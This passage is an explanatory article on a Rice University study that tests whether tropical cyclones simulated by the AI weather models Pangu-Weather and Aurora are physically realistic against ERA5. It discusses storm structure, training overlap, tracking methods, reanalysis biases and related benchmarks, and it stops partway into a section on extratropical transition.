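# The Rice University study of physical realism in AI hurricane models

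## What the study asked and what it found

Weng and Gori (2025), in *Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones*, asked whether tropical cyclones (called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific when strong) behave realistically in AI weather forecasts. Unlike physics-based models, AI weather models are neural networks that predict the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in past data. The study ran two of them, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, on storms from 2020 to 2025 and compared the output with ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather. The simulated storms had realistic paths, speeds and outer sizes, and Aurora reproduced storm strength better than Pangu-Weather. Both models simulated the storms' cores less well, putting the strongest winds too far from the centre, especially in extreme storms. The winds were also consistent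 with the pressure field less often than they are in ERA5.

Yanmo Weng, the first author, is a postdoctoral researcher at Rice University in Houston. Avantika Gori, the corresponding author, is an assistant professor of civil and environmental engineering there. The US National Science Foundation funded the work. Weng and Gori posted their preprint on 26 November 2025, and the *Journal of Geophysical Research: Atmospheres* lists the article under 21 January 2026. Rice announced the study on 11 March 2026. The announcement, *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, says the study covered roughly 200 storms, all from outside the models' training periods.

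That number matters because the test is climatological, meaning it checks whether a simulated population of storms has the right shares of weak and strong, small and large, and slow and fast ones. An ordinary forecast check measures how far the prediction for a single storm was from the truth. Weng told Rice University that many earlier evaluations had looked at only one or two cyclones, which is too few to show a distribution. The pair also checked extratropical transition, the change of a tropical cyclone into a mid-latitude storm that draws its energy from temperature contrasts, and found that both models reproduced its frequency and timing reasonably well.

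### The parts of a storm

The eye of a mature tropical cyclone is a calm and often clear area at the storm's centre, typically 30 to 65 km across. Air pressure is lowest there, as much as 15 percent below the pressure outside the storm. This lowest pressure, called the central pressure, is one of the two usual measures of a storm's strength, or intensity.

The eyewall, a ring of tall thunderstorms around the eye, contains the strongest winds. The second measure of intensity is the maximum sustained wind, which is the highest wind speed 10 metres above the surface, averaged over one minute (the American convention) or ten minutes. Weng and Gori measure a storm's inner size by its radius of maximum wind, the distance from the storm's centre to these peak winds. This radius tends to shrink as a storm strengthens, so a very strong storm with a very wide ring of peak wind should raise suspicion.

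Farther out, the wind weakens gradually, often over hundreds of kilometres. Outer size is the distance at which it drops to a chosen low speed. Inner and outer size are separate properties, so a model can get one right and the other wrong, which is roughly what happened in this study.

There is a physical reason to expect that pattern. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, lists track, intensity and structure (size and shape) as the three things that determine a cyclone's effects. Track depends mostly on large-scale air currents, while intensity seems to depend heavily on fine-scale exchanges of heat and moisture in and around the core. A model that represents the broad flow well can therefore predict a storm's track well without representing its core well.

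### How a physics-based model makes a forecast

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the temperature, humidity, wind and pressure at one moment in every cell of a three-dimensional grid covering the whole atmosphere. Observations never cover every cell, so forecasting centres fill the gaps by adjusting a recent short forecast towards the observations, a procedure called data assimilation.

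The computer works forward from this initial state. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) lists the main equations it uses, which describe fluid motion, heat and the conservation of mass. The computer solves them approximately for a short interval, using the state of each cell and its neighbours, then starts the next interval from the result. It repeats this many times to produce a ten-day forecast. The model's builders add approximate formulas for the combined effect on each cell of clouds and thunderstorms smaller than the cell. These formulas, the grid and the initial state all introduce errors.

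A single ten-day weather simulation can take hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of nodes, according to *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023). As the grid gets finer, the amount of computation grows faster than the number of cells, because a finer grid also needs shorter time intervals. This has long been a problem for simulating tropical cyclones, because the core needs a fine grid, the steering currents need a very large domain, and combining the two takes too much computation.

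### How an AI weather model makes one

The AI model starts from the same kind of initial state, which it treats as a stack of maps, one for each variable at each height, but it then processes that state differently.

The network's makers first train it on an archive of past weather. They run it on the weather at one moment and compare its output with the archived weather some hours later. The usual step is six or twelve hours, according to Sun et al. in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error slightly. After many thousands of repetitions, the makers freeze the parameters. Forecasting then only requires running the finished network.

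Aurora works in steps of six. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, describe a network Φ that takes two states of the atmosphere, the current one and the one before it, and returns the next. With time in hours and a hat over predicted states, the first steps are:

$$\hat X_{6} = \Phi(X_{-6}, X_{0}), \qquad \hat X_{12} = \Phi(X_{0}, \hat X_{6}), \qquad \hat X_{18} = \Phi(\hat X_{6}, \hat X_{12})$$

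The network makes its first prediction from the initial data alone. For the second, one of the two inputs is its own earlier prediction, and from the third onwards both are. A five-day forecast takes 20 such steps, and an error in an early step carries into all the later ones.

This loop contains no equations of motion. Any physical regularity in the output has to come from the training data, and nothing forces the network to preserve it. Bi and colleagues give this as a reason errors can grow faster over repeated steps in AI models than in physics-based ones.

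The AI model Pangu-Weather computes a 24-hour forecast in 1.4 seconds on one graphics processor. Bi and colleagues report that this is more than 10,000 times faster than the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). That speed is attractive to anyone who wants to simulate thousands of storms to estimate the odds of a rare flood, so it is worth checking whether the storms are realistic before using them to design a sea wall.

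The AI models still depend on physics-based ones. Their training archives and initial states come largely from physics-based models. Bodnar and colleagues say that Aurora, for example, still needs a conventional assimilation system to supply its starting point.

### Pangu-Weather and Aurora

| | Pangu-Weather | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Huawei Cloud | Microsoft Research |
| Journal publication | *Nature*, July 2023 | *Nature*, May 2025 |
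| Parameters | about 256 million, in four networks | 1.3 billion |
| Grid spacing | 0.25° (about 28 km) | 0.25°, with a 0.1° version |
| Training data | ERA5, 1979–2017 | ERA5 plus other reanalyses, analyses, forecasts and climate simulations |
| Input | one state | two successive states |
| Time step | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Training objective | mean absolute error | mean absolute error |

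Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, each with a different time step, and combines them to reach a given forecast time in as few steps as possible. For a 56-hour forecast, it runs the 24-hour network twice, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice. Using fewer steps reduces accumulated error, but Bi and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts for neighbouring hours can come from different combinations of networks and may not follow smoothly from one another.

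Each state has 69 maps. Five variables (temperature, humidity, two components of wind, and geopotential, which expresses the height of a pressure surface) are mapped at 13 levels of the atmosphere. The other four maps describe the surface: temperature at 2 metres, two components of wind at 10 metres, and sea-level pressure. The surface wind and pressure maps are enough to determine a storm's central pressure, maximum wind and radius of maximum wind, but in training the surface group counted a quarter as much as the upper-air group.

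Aurora's developers pretrained it on more than a million hours of data from many sources to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. They then fine-tuned it for particular tasks, including forecasting weather, ocean waves and air pollution, and for longer sequences of steps. The journal version of their work, *A foundation model for the Earth system*, by Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, appeared on 29 May 2025.

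Adding more varied datasets improved Aurora's predictions in its developers' tests, especially of extreme values. This may help explain why its cyclones had more realistic strengths than Pangu-Weather's. But Aurora also has about five times as many parameters and three times as many layers in its main network (48 versus 16), so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of the data.

### Reanalysis and best track

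The Rice study used ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, as its reference for judging simulated storms. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model, using the same assimilation procedure that produces the initial state for a forecast. ERA5 covers the whole globe hourly over several decades, on a grid of about 28 km, and is the main source of training data for most AI weather models. Its storms are often weaker than the real ones, so, as Rice University cautions, a match with ERA5 does not guarantee accuracy.

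A best track is a forecasting agency's estimate of a storm's position, strength and size at regular intervals. Analysts prepare it after the storm ends, using all the satellite, aircraft, ship and land observations they can find. The International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship (IBTrACS) collects best tracks from around the world, and Bi and colleagues used it to check the positions of Pangu-Weather's cyclones.

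Best tracks are more accurate than ERA5 about a storm's strength, but they describe the storm with only a few numbers. ERA5 provides the wind and pressure values at every grid point, which are needed to test the full wind field, but its grid is so coarse that a storm's eye spans only one or two cells.

### Why a good average score can hide a bad storm

AI weather models became known for their low average error. To calculate the standard score, root-mean-square error, researchers square the difference between forecast and truth at every grid point on Earth, average the squares with a weight for latitude, and take the square root. When Pangu-Weather's developers tested it against ERA5, it had a lower error than ECMWF's physics-based system for every variable they tested.

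A cyclone's core has little effect on a global average. A circle of 100 km radius covers about 0.006 percent of the Earth's surface, so a model could leave out the core of every storm on the planet and its global score would barely change. Scoring forecasts on a coarse grid hides the core further. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, the paper on the part-physical, part-neural model NeuralGCM, compares several models after converting their forecasts to a 1.5° grid. Each cell of that grid is about 167 km wide at the equator, large enough to contain a whole eye and eyewall. The same paper measures physical consistency separately from accuracy, which seems right.

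An unrealistic forecast can even have a lower average error than a realistic one. Suppose a cyclone will hit one of three places with equal odds, bringing a wind of 50 metres per second there while the other two places have 10. A forecast that puts a full-strength storm at one of the three is exactly right a third of the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 40 at two places, the one where it predicted the storm and the one where the storm arrived. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The forecast's expected absolute error, added up over the three places, is about 53. A forecast of 10 everywhere, with no storm at all, is always wrong by 40 at one place, so its total is only 40. If the errors are squared, the best forecast is a weak storm spread across all three places, with winds of about 23 metres per second.

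Both models were trained to minimize mean absolute error, so both had this incentive to some degree. A storm's position is seldom that uncertain six hours ahead, so the effect of a single six-hour step should be mild. It should be larger for Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network and for the stage of Aurora's training that covers longer sequences. Bi and colleagues did find that Pangu-Weather's three-day forecasts had smoother contours than ECMWF's, and they warned that smoothing raises the risk of underestimating extreme weather. In their earlier preprint, the AI models generally underestimated extremes more as forecast time increased, while ECMWF's underestimation stayed mostly the same.

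The training objective in both models also doesn't penalize a mismatch between wind and pressure, because it adds up the errors of each variable separately. If a forecast makes the central pressure slightly too low and the winds slightly too weak, it incurs a small penalty for each error but none for the mismatch, even though a storm with that pressure field ought to have stronger winds.

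## Choosing the storms, the models and the reference data

Weng and Gori studied roughly 200 storms from the 2020 to 2025 seasons in the North Atlantic and the western North Pacific. Agencies observe both basins well, so the records there are better than in most other places. Because the study covers only these two basins, its results may not apply to the Indian Ocean or the South Pacific.

### What 200 storms can show

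A model may make one typhoon too weak because of a poor initial state or chance, but if it makes 150 out of 200 too weak, it has a bias. Gori told Rice University that forecasters can adjust for this kind of systematic error instead of relying on the raw output, but they first need enough storms to detect it.

A single storm provides limited evidence. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) compared AI and physics-based forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which hit north-west Europe in late 2023. Its analysis did not support the conclusion that the AI winds fitted the pressure field less well. Ciarán was a mid-latitude storm, so the case is not directly comparable, but Weng and Gori did find a difference from ERA5 when they examined a similar question across a large set of tropical cyclones.

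A large set of storms also makes it possible to check whether a model produces the right mix of storm strengths, which the usual error score does not measure. For example, suppose three storms have true peak winds of 20, 40 and 60 metres per second. Model A gives all three a wind of 40, and model B gives them 40, 60 and 20. A's average error is about 13 and B's is about 27, so a forecaster would prefer A. But an engineer who used A to estimate how often a coast gets winds of 60 would conclude that it never does, while B has exactly the right mix of strengths. Weng and Gori want to know whether AI storms are fit for hazard work, so they need a test that measures this mix and that model A would fail.

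Model B is a terrible forecaster, but it would score perfectly in a comparison of distributions, because such a comparison can't show whether the model gave the right wind to the right storm.

Two hundred storms is also a small sample for studying extremes, since the strongest 5 percent are only ten storms. Each storm supplies many six-hourly snapshots, but these resemble one another, so they add less information than the same number of independent snapshots would. The finding that cores are too wide is therefore better supported for cyclones in general than for the most extreme ones, where the error was largest.

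### Did the models train on these storms?

Rice University says the storms were new to the models. The published training years support this for Pangu-Weather but not for Aurora.

| Model or version | Years in the training data | Overlap with 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 1979–2017 | none |
| Aurora, pretraining | various, up to 2020 | 2020 |
| Aurora, fine-tuned at 0.25° | the above, plus 2016–2021 | 2020 and 2021 |
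| Aurora, fine-tuned at 0.1° | pretraining data, plus 2016–2022 | 2020 to 2022 |

For Pangu-Weather, Bi and colleagues used 2019 for validation (checking the model during development) and kept 2018, 2020 and 2021 for testing.

Bodnar and colleagues list ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020 among Aurora's pretraining sets. They evidently included all of 2020, because they report 368,180 hourly steps and those 42 years contain 368,184 hours. Six of their other pretraining datasets also run to 2020. They then fine-tuned the model to forecast cyclone tracks, using ECMWF's initial states from 2016 to 2021. So Aurora's training overlaps with between one and three of the six seasons in the Rice study, depending on the version. Even 2020 alone is a meaningful overlap, because the Atlantic had a record 30 named storms that year.

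Overlap between the test storms and the training data can make a model look better than it is. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on those sequences of weather maps, so its errors tend to be smaller on them than on new weather. This probably matters most for the rarest storms, since the model has few similar ones to learn from. Sun et al. use the term "gray swan" for an extreme that is possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. A 2020 storm stronger than any before it would be a gray swan for Pangu-Weather but a training example for Aurora. This complicates the comparison, because Aurora's more realistic storm strength is the clearest difference the study found between the two models.

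Pretraining on data from 2020 probably has little effect. Aurora's pretraining archive has almost 11 million time steps, and pretraining ran for 150,000 steps on 32 processors. If each processor handled one example per step, the network trained on 4.8 million examples, less than half the archive, which would make it hard to memorize a typhoon. The fine-tuning data are more worrying because the 0.25° set has fewer than 9,000 time steps, so the network may well have trained on each of them several times. Weng and Gori could easily settle the matter by repeating the comparison with only the storms from 2023 onwards.

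### Finding a storm in a grid of numbers

A weather model produces a series of maps of pressure, wind and temperature. The storms on these maps aren't labelled, so a researcher needs a tracking program to identify which features are cyclones and follow them from one map to the next.

TempestExtremes, a widely used tracking program, first searches each map for places where a minimum in surface pressure lies beneath a core of warm air, then joins these candidates into tracks (*Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, 2025). The warm core separates tropical cyclones from most mid-latitude storms. Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues (2026) used the following settings for TempestExtremes in *TCBench*, a public benchmark of cyclone forecasts. One degree is about 111 km.

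1. Find each local minimum in sea-level pressure, and keep it if the pressure rises by at least 2 hPa within 5.5° on all sides.
2. Check for a warm core. Warm air expands, so the layer between the 500 and 300 hPa pressure surfaces should be at least 6 metres thicker near the centre than it is within 6.5° around it.
3. Where two candidates are less than 6° apart, merge them.
4. Record the strongest wind within 2° of the centre.
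5. Link candidates on successive maps if they are within 8° of each other.
6. Discard any track that lasts less than 12 hours, has winds of 10 metres per second on fewer than two maps, or never comes within 50° of the equator.

Each of these numbers is a choice. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), another benchmark, acknowledges that there is no objective definition of how to track a cyclone's centre. Its tracker uses best tracks to limit where it searches. Bodnar and colleagues used a much simpler method for Aurora's track forecasts, following the lowest sea-level pressure from one prediction to the next.

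Some settings have to change with the data. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) reports that the developers of GenCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, raised the linking distance from 8° to 12° because they evaluated forecasts every 12 hours. A fast storm can travel more than 8° in that time, so the default setting would have split its track in two.

Other effects are harder to predict. In *Improvements in Tropical Cyclone Representation in JRA-3Q over ERA5*, Han, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) used a tracker called SyCLoPS, which checks the humidity high above a storm. It was missing many real North Atlantic cyclones because it classed them as subtropical. When they lowered the humidity threshold from 20 to 5 percent, the tracker found more of the real storms in ERA5 and added relatively few false ones. In JRA-55, an older Japanese reanalysis, the same change recovered few real storms and added many more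 false ones. So a setting that suits one dataset can be wrong for another, and the default settings of TempestExtremes come from six-hourly analyses that are more like ERA5 than like a smooth ten-day AI forecast.

The obvious precaution is to run the same tracker with the same settings on both the AI output and the reference data. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) does this for an AI climate model and ERA5, so that any differences in the tracks come from the atmospheric fields.

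That solves most of the problem but leaves a selection effect. Suppose ERA5 contains ten storms and an AI model makes all ten slightly too weak. If the four weakest fail the pressure test, the tracker drops them, and the average strength of the remaining six may be higher than the ERA5 average, making it appear that the model makes storms too strong. Readers therefore need a count of the missing storms to interpret a distribution of storm strengths.

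A storm's strength can be estimated without tracking it. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, point to earlier work in which four trackers behaved appreciably differently on the same ERA5 data. They therefore used no tracker and gave a statistical model everything within 30° of the storm's known starting position in each direction, an area that still contains over 95 percent of storm centres five days later. This method doesn't produce a track or a size, so it would not have been enough for the Rice study.

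### How far ERA5 is from the real storms

ERA5 and the best tracks in IBTrACS measure slightly different things, as Gomez and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper. ERA5 gives an instantaneous wind averaged over a grid cell, while a best track gives an estimate of the highest sustained wind anywhere in the storm. Best-track winds are also recorded in steps of 5 knots (about 2.6 metres per second), and pressures in steps of 5 hPa. These differences explain only part of the gap between the two datasets. Reanalyses underestimate cyclone winds by more than their coarse grids alone would cause, though they are somewhat more accurate on central pressure.

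A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the grid alone takes away. Imagine a compact typhoon with a peak wind of 70 metres per second at 20 km from its centre. Let the wind rise in proportion to the distance $r$ (in km) inside that radius, and fall with the square root of distance outside it:

$$V(r) = \begin{cases} 70\,\dfrac{r}{20} & r \le 20 \\[2ex] 70\sqrt{\dfrac{20}{r}} & r > 20 \end{cases}$$

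An ERA5 cell is about 28 km wide. The windiest 28 km stretch along a line out from the centre runs from about 14 to 42 km, and the average wind there is

$$\frac{1}{28}\left(\int_{14}^{20} 3.5\,r\,dr + \int_{20}^{42} 70\sqrt{\frac{20}{r}}\,dr\right) \approx \frac{357 + 1258}{28} \approx 58.$$

So even a perfect reanalysis on this grid would lose 12 metres per second. If ERA5 weakens this typhoon further, to a peak wind of 40, and an AI model also produces 40, the AI storm matches ERA5's peak exactly but is 30 metres per second below the best track's 70. Because the force of the wind on a wall grows roughly with the square of its speed, the real typhoon pushes about three times as hard as the AI one. The 70 and the 40 are invented, but cases like this are the reason for Rice University's caution about ERA5.

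Han and colleagues compared storm strength in ERA5, JRA-55 and JRA-3Q (the newest Japanese reanalysis) with observations since 2000. All three reproduced the most common central pressures, around 990 to 1,000 hPa, but had too few storms with very low pressure. ERA5's surface winds also fell further short of the observed winds at the same central pressure. A model trained on ERA5 would probably learn this mismatch along with the weak storms.

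ERA5's reliability is more mixed for storm size. Han and colleagues cite work showing that it represents cyclone size and structure better than earlier reanalyses do. It should represent outer size fairly well, since outer size spans many grid cells. Inner size is less reliable, because a grid with 28 km cells can't precisely locate a wind peak 20 km from the storm's centre, and it probably places the peak too far out in compact storms. If so, the Rice result understates the AI models' error in inner size, because their cores are wider than ERA5's, which are already too wide.

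### A second reanalysis

Han and colleagues also tested how many real storms each reanalysis contains. They ran SyCLoPS on each one and compared the tracks with storms in IBTrACS whose winds had reached at least 17.5 metres per second. They counted an observed storm as found if the tracker put a cyclone within 2° of its recorded position at the same time. A false alarm was a track that never came that close to any recorded storm. These are the results for the whole globe from 1979 to 2024 (2023 for JRA-55):

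| Reanalysis | Grid spacing | Observed storms found | False alarms, as a share of tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 0.25° | 78% | 11% |
| JRA-3Q | 0.375° | 90% | 6% |
| JRA-55 | 0.563° | 65% | 5% |

More than a fifth of the world's cyclones are therefore either missing from the reanalysis that Weng and Gori used as the reference or don't meet this tracker's criteria there. JRA-3Q has a coarser grid than ERA5 but misses fewer cyclones, so resolution can't be the whole explanation.

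Much of JRA-3Q's advantage probably comes from "bogussing", feeding made-up observations of a storm into the reanalysis where real ones are sparse. The Japan Meteorological Agency takes the central pressure from the best track, builds an artificial three-dimensional vortex around it, and samples that vortex as if instruments had measured it. ERA5 did something similar only for the years before 1979, and used a single pressure value for each record. Han and colleagues think JRA-3Q's underlying model is also less biased, because artificial storms would not explain why it has fewer false alarms.

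JRA-3Q contains the storms in IBTrACS partly because its makers used IBTrACS to insert artificial vortices, a practice called bogussing, so its scores are not a fully independent test of its quality. In data from 1951 to 1978, Han and colleagues found cases in which a well-organized cyclone appeared within six hours where there had been no closed low-pressure centre, which is not how real cyclones form. The artificial vortices are also built to obey gradient wind balance, so using JRA-3Q to check whether AI winds agree with the pressure field would partly mean comparing the AI models with a formula.

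ERA5 is a defensible reference for the Rice study when the question is how well the two models reproduce their training data. Both were trained on ERA5, so a difference between their storms and ERA5's points to something they failed to reproduce. Where the storms match, the models may share ERA5's errors, so storm strength in particular also needs to be checked against the best tracks.

Best tracks also have faults. Agencies define intensity differently and have no common rule for when a storm's record begins. The choice of agency can also affect how a reanalysis scores. When Han and colleagues switched from US wind estimates to those of the agency officially responsible for each basin, ERA5's false alarms rose from 11 to 14 percent. These problems are small compared with a wind that is 30 metres per second too low.

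### TCBench, a test against best tracks

TCBench, first released in January 2026, takes the opposite approach to the Rice study on almost every point. It uses IBTrACS as its reference, covers all ocean basins, and scores each forecast, up to five days ahead, against the storm it was meant to predict. To prevent training overlap, Gomez and colleagues divide the storms by calendar year and reserve 2023 for testing. None of their baseline models trained on that year.

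TCBench can show that a storm as strong as the one in ERA5 is too weak, which the Rice comparison can't. But it scores only position, maximum wind and central pressure, so a model could put its strongest winds twice as far from the center as they should be and still score just as well.

The TCBench comparison includes Pangu-Weather but not Aurora. It also includes several other AI models and two physics-based systems, ECMWF's IFS and the American GEFS. All of them predicted tracks much better than simple baselines at most forecast times. FNV3P2, a Google DeepMind model built for cyclones, was the most accurate.

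Strength was much harder to forecast. For the first few days, the models' raw forecasts of wind and pressure were generally worse than assuming the storm would not change. Most models beat that assumption from about three days onwards. GEFS was among the best, while Pangu-Weather's raw output was inaccurate. After a statistical correction, though, Pangu-Weather's forecasts were as good as or better than those of much more sophisticated models, so its storms contain useful information about strength even where the winds are wrong.

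Most of the models also had little or no ability to predict rapid intensification, which TCBench defines as a rise in maximum wind of at least 30 knots (about 15 metres per second) in 24 hours. FNV3P2 and the corrected version of Pangu-Weather did best. The Rice study's results are consistent with this, as Pangu-Weather's largest errors in strength were in the most intense storms.

TCBench's scores for Pangu-Weather are probably somewhat generous. Gomez and colleagues started its forecasts from ERA5, which draws on observations made after the starting time that a real-time forecaster wouldn't have. They also leave missed storms out of the error scores and count them separately. Only AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, produced a usable prediction for more than half of the cases, so the track and intensity errors of all the other models cover only the minority of cases in which the model had a storm to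 score.

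## Testing where the storms go and how fast

Pangu-Weather and Aurora did best on the storms' paths. Weng and Gori report that both models reproduced where storms travel (track density) and how fast they move (forward speed). Gori told Rice University that the models were also highly consistent about where the storms made landfall.

Track density is the number of storm tracks that cross each cell of a grid over the ocean during some period. Researchers usually smooth the counts, because a few hundred tracks leave many cells empty. Jin, Ritchie and Holbrook (2026), in *Synoptic climatology of extratropical transition of tropical cyclones over the Southern Hemisphere*, used cells 1.25° wide (about 140 km) and a Gaussian filter, which spreads each count over the neighbouring cells.

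Forward speed is the speed of the whole storm across the map, as opposed to the speed of the wind inside it. It equals the distance between two successive positions of the centre divided by the time between them. Suppose a hurricane moves from 25°N, 75°W to 26°N, 76°W in six hours. A degree of latitude is about 111 km, and a degree of longitude shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, so the speed is

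$$v \approx \frac{111\sqrt{1^2 + (\cos 25.5^\circ)^2}}{6} \approx 25 \text{ km per hour}.$$

The researcher repeats this for every pair of positions and compares the resulting distribution of speeds with the one from ERA5. The grid limits the precision of these speeds. If the tracker puts each centre on a grid point, the recorded position of a storm heading due north can only move in steps of about 28 km, so its six-hourly speeds are multiples of 4.6 km per hour. This spacing is coarse for a storm that has almost stalled, but it affects ERA5 in the same way.

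Track density and forward speed reveal different errors. A storm adds one track to a cell's count whether it crosses the cell in six hours or two days, so a model could move every storm at half the correct speed without changing the track density.

### The same map with different landfalls

Suppose four hurricanes reach a coast with two towns 300 km apart. The first and third hit the western town, and the second and fourth hit the eastern one. A model sends each storm to the wrong town. Its track density matches the real one exactly, with two tracks over each town, but all four landfall forecasts are off by 300 km, and an emergency manager who relied on them would have evacuated the wrong town each time.

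A mix-up this bad is unlikely in forecasts that start from the real weather a few days before landfall. Smaller errors can still go unseen on the map, especially after smoothing. If the filter in Jin and colleagues' study has a width of two cells, it spreads each track over roughly 280 km on either side, so landfalls that miss by 150 km in random directions would barely change the map.

Track density is better at revealing repeated errors. If a model turned every Atlantic hurricane north a day too early, it would leave too few tracks in the western Caribbean and too many near Bermuda. An average position error would not reveal this, because it measures distance but not direction. Gori connected good tracks with evacuation decisions, but those decisions depend on the individual storm, so scoring forecasts one at a time is a better test of whether a model can guide them.

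### The 2023 season, forecast by forecast

*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) tested Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and two versions of NVIDIA's FourCastNet on every tropical cyclone in the Northern Hemisphere from May to November 2023, using more than 1,200 forecasts. None of the four models had trained on data from 2023.

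The researchers followed the scoring rules that the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) applies to its own forecasts. The track error is the distance along the Earth's surface between the forecast position and the best-track position at the same time. In most of the comparisons, a case counts only if every model has a forecast for it, so a model can't score better because it lacks forecasts for the hard cases.

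GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the newer FourCastNet predicted storm tracks about as accurately as ECMWF's physics-based model. From the fourth day onwards, GraphCast's errors were up to 13 percent smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI models' average track error after five days was about 300 km.

Pangu-Weather kept a recognisable storm for seven days in more than 98 percent of cases, but in TCBench most models had a storm that could be scored in fewer than half of cases. DeMaria and colleagues ran Pangu-Weather only in six-hour steps, without its 24-hour network, which may have made its score slightly worse.

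Runs of global models, including AI ones, usually finish too late for forecasters to use, because they can't start without an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The NHC therefore takes the run from six hours earlier, compares its predicted position for the present with the storm's actual position, and shifts the whole predicted track by the difference. DeMaria and colleagues adjusted the AI models' tracks in the same way for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. All of them except the older FourCastNet matched the accuracy of the official forecasts for about three days and had smaller errors at four and five days. GraphCast's errors were 15 percent smaller than those of the best physics-based model at four days and 28 percent smaller at five.

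The NHC's most accurate track guidance is usually a consensus, a simple average of several models' predicted positions. An average works best when the models' errors differ. If one model puts a storm 100 km too far east and another puts it 100 km too far west, the average is right. AI models forecast very differently from physics-based ones, so DeMaria and colleagues added them to a consensus of six conventional models. Adding any one AI model improved the consensus by up to 5 percent at longer ranges, and adding all four cut its five-day error by 11 percent. The NHC's own five-day Atlantic forecasts had improved by about 2 percent a year since 2001, so the 11 percent cut equals more than five years of improvement at that rate.

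Averaging works poorly when the forecasts split into groups. If half the models forecast that a storm will pass east of an island and half forecast that it will pass west, the average track crosses the island, which no model predicted. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) shows a real example from Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, when ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts split into several clusters.

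The models' developers had found somewhat larger advantages than DeMaria and colleagues did. Bi and colleagues tested Pangu-Weather on 88 named storms from 2018 and found clearly smaller position errors than ECMWF's at the middle forecast times. DeMaria and colleagues suggest that such results may differ from theirs partly because the models started from different initial states. They started every AI model from the American analysis that forecasters have in real time, while earlier tests had used ERA5 or ECMWF's analysis.

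DeMaria and colleagues didn't test Aurora, so the best comparable evidence for it comes from its developers. Bodnar and colleagues found that a single Aurora forecast beat the official track forecasts of several agencies at every lead time they checked, across all cyclones in 2022 and 2023. The version they used had not been trained on data from those years. In 2025, a newer model, Google DeepMind's FGN, had better track scores than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms that Chalumeau and colleagues compared.

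### Why the path is the easier part

The surrounding winds carry a tropical cyclone along. Landsea, in *What determines the movement of tropical cyclones?*, says this steering flow extends from the surface to a height of about 12 km. In the tropics, storms usually move west along the equatorward side of the subtropical ridge, a long belt of high pressure. Many Atlantic storms then turn north around the ridge's western end (recurvature). Dorst, in *What is the average forward speed of a hurricane?*, notes that storms usually slow down as they turn and can speed up again in the mid-latitudes. A model that places the ridge correctly therefore gets much of the path and speed right.

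According to the US weather agency NOAA, large-scale winds account for 80 to 90 percent of a hurricane's motion. The rest is the storm's own drift. The effect of the Earth's rotation on moving air grows with distance from the equator, so air changes spin as the storm carries it north or south. This creates two weak eddies beside the storm. In the Northern Hemisphere, the flow between them pushes the storm north-west at about 1 metre per second, or 86 km a day, which is enough to matter in a forecast.

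An AI model's training data contain many examples of steering winds. Pangu-Weather's training period covers about 340,000 hours of weather, every one of which includes ridges, troughs and jet streams. Cyclones cover only about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to a figure cited by Chalumeau and colleagues. Steering features are also much larger. A 3,000 km ridge is more than 100 grid cells long, while a storm's eye is one or two cells across. Misplacing the ridge causes errors in thousands of cells at once, and training strongly corrects such errors.

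The 2023 results fit this explanation. DeMaria and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which Pangu-Weather did not properly represent motions smaller than about 500 to 700 km. Those distances are wider than the inner part of a hurricane, yet the model's track forecasts were about as good as ECMWF's.

*Track-Dependent Links between Tropical Cyclones and Extratropical Predictability* (Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence that a coarse grid is enough for the broad flow. Zhang compared ECMWF's physics-based model (on a grid of about 18 km) with NeuralGCM (on a 1.4° grid, about 155 km) in 108 forecasts that began near the formation of a cyclone. Outside the tropics, the two were mostly indistinguishable after the fourth day. But NeuralGCM was worse at first in the tropics, where most of these storms spend their early days. It is also partly physics-based, so its success is weaker evidence about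 purely learned models such as Pangu-Weather.

Steering becomes harder to predict when the ridge is weak or changing. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examines Typhoon Khanun, which turned suddenly in 2023. It reports that Pangu-Weather kept up with physics-based models for only one or two days. Over one to five days, its average error was smaller than the human forecasters' but larger than the physics-based models'. The study also found that AI models tend to do better when the western Pacific's subtropical high is strong. Khanun is a single storm, so it can't show how often such errors happen, but it shows that a good seasonal average can include a large error.

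### When a cyclone stops being tropical

Many storms that recurve go through extratropical transition as they move over cooler water into stronger wind shear, where warm and cold air masses meet. *Objective Indicators of the Life Cycle Evolution of Extratropical Transition* (Evans and Hart, 2003) describes the typical result as a lopsided storm moving at 10 metres per second or more. Its peak winds are usually much weaker than before, but its gales often cover a far larger area.

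Transition has no universally accepted definition, so Evans and Hart proposed two measurements that anyone can make from gridded data. Both use the layer of air between 900 and 600 hPa, within 500 km of the storm's centre.

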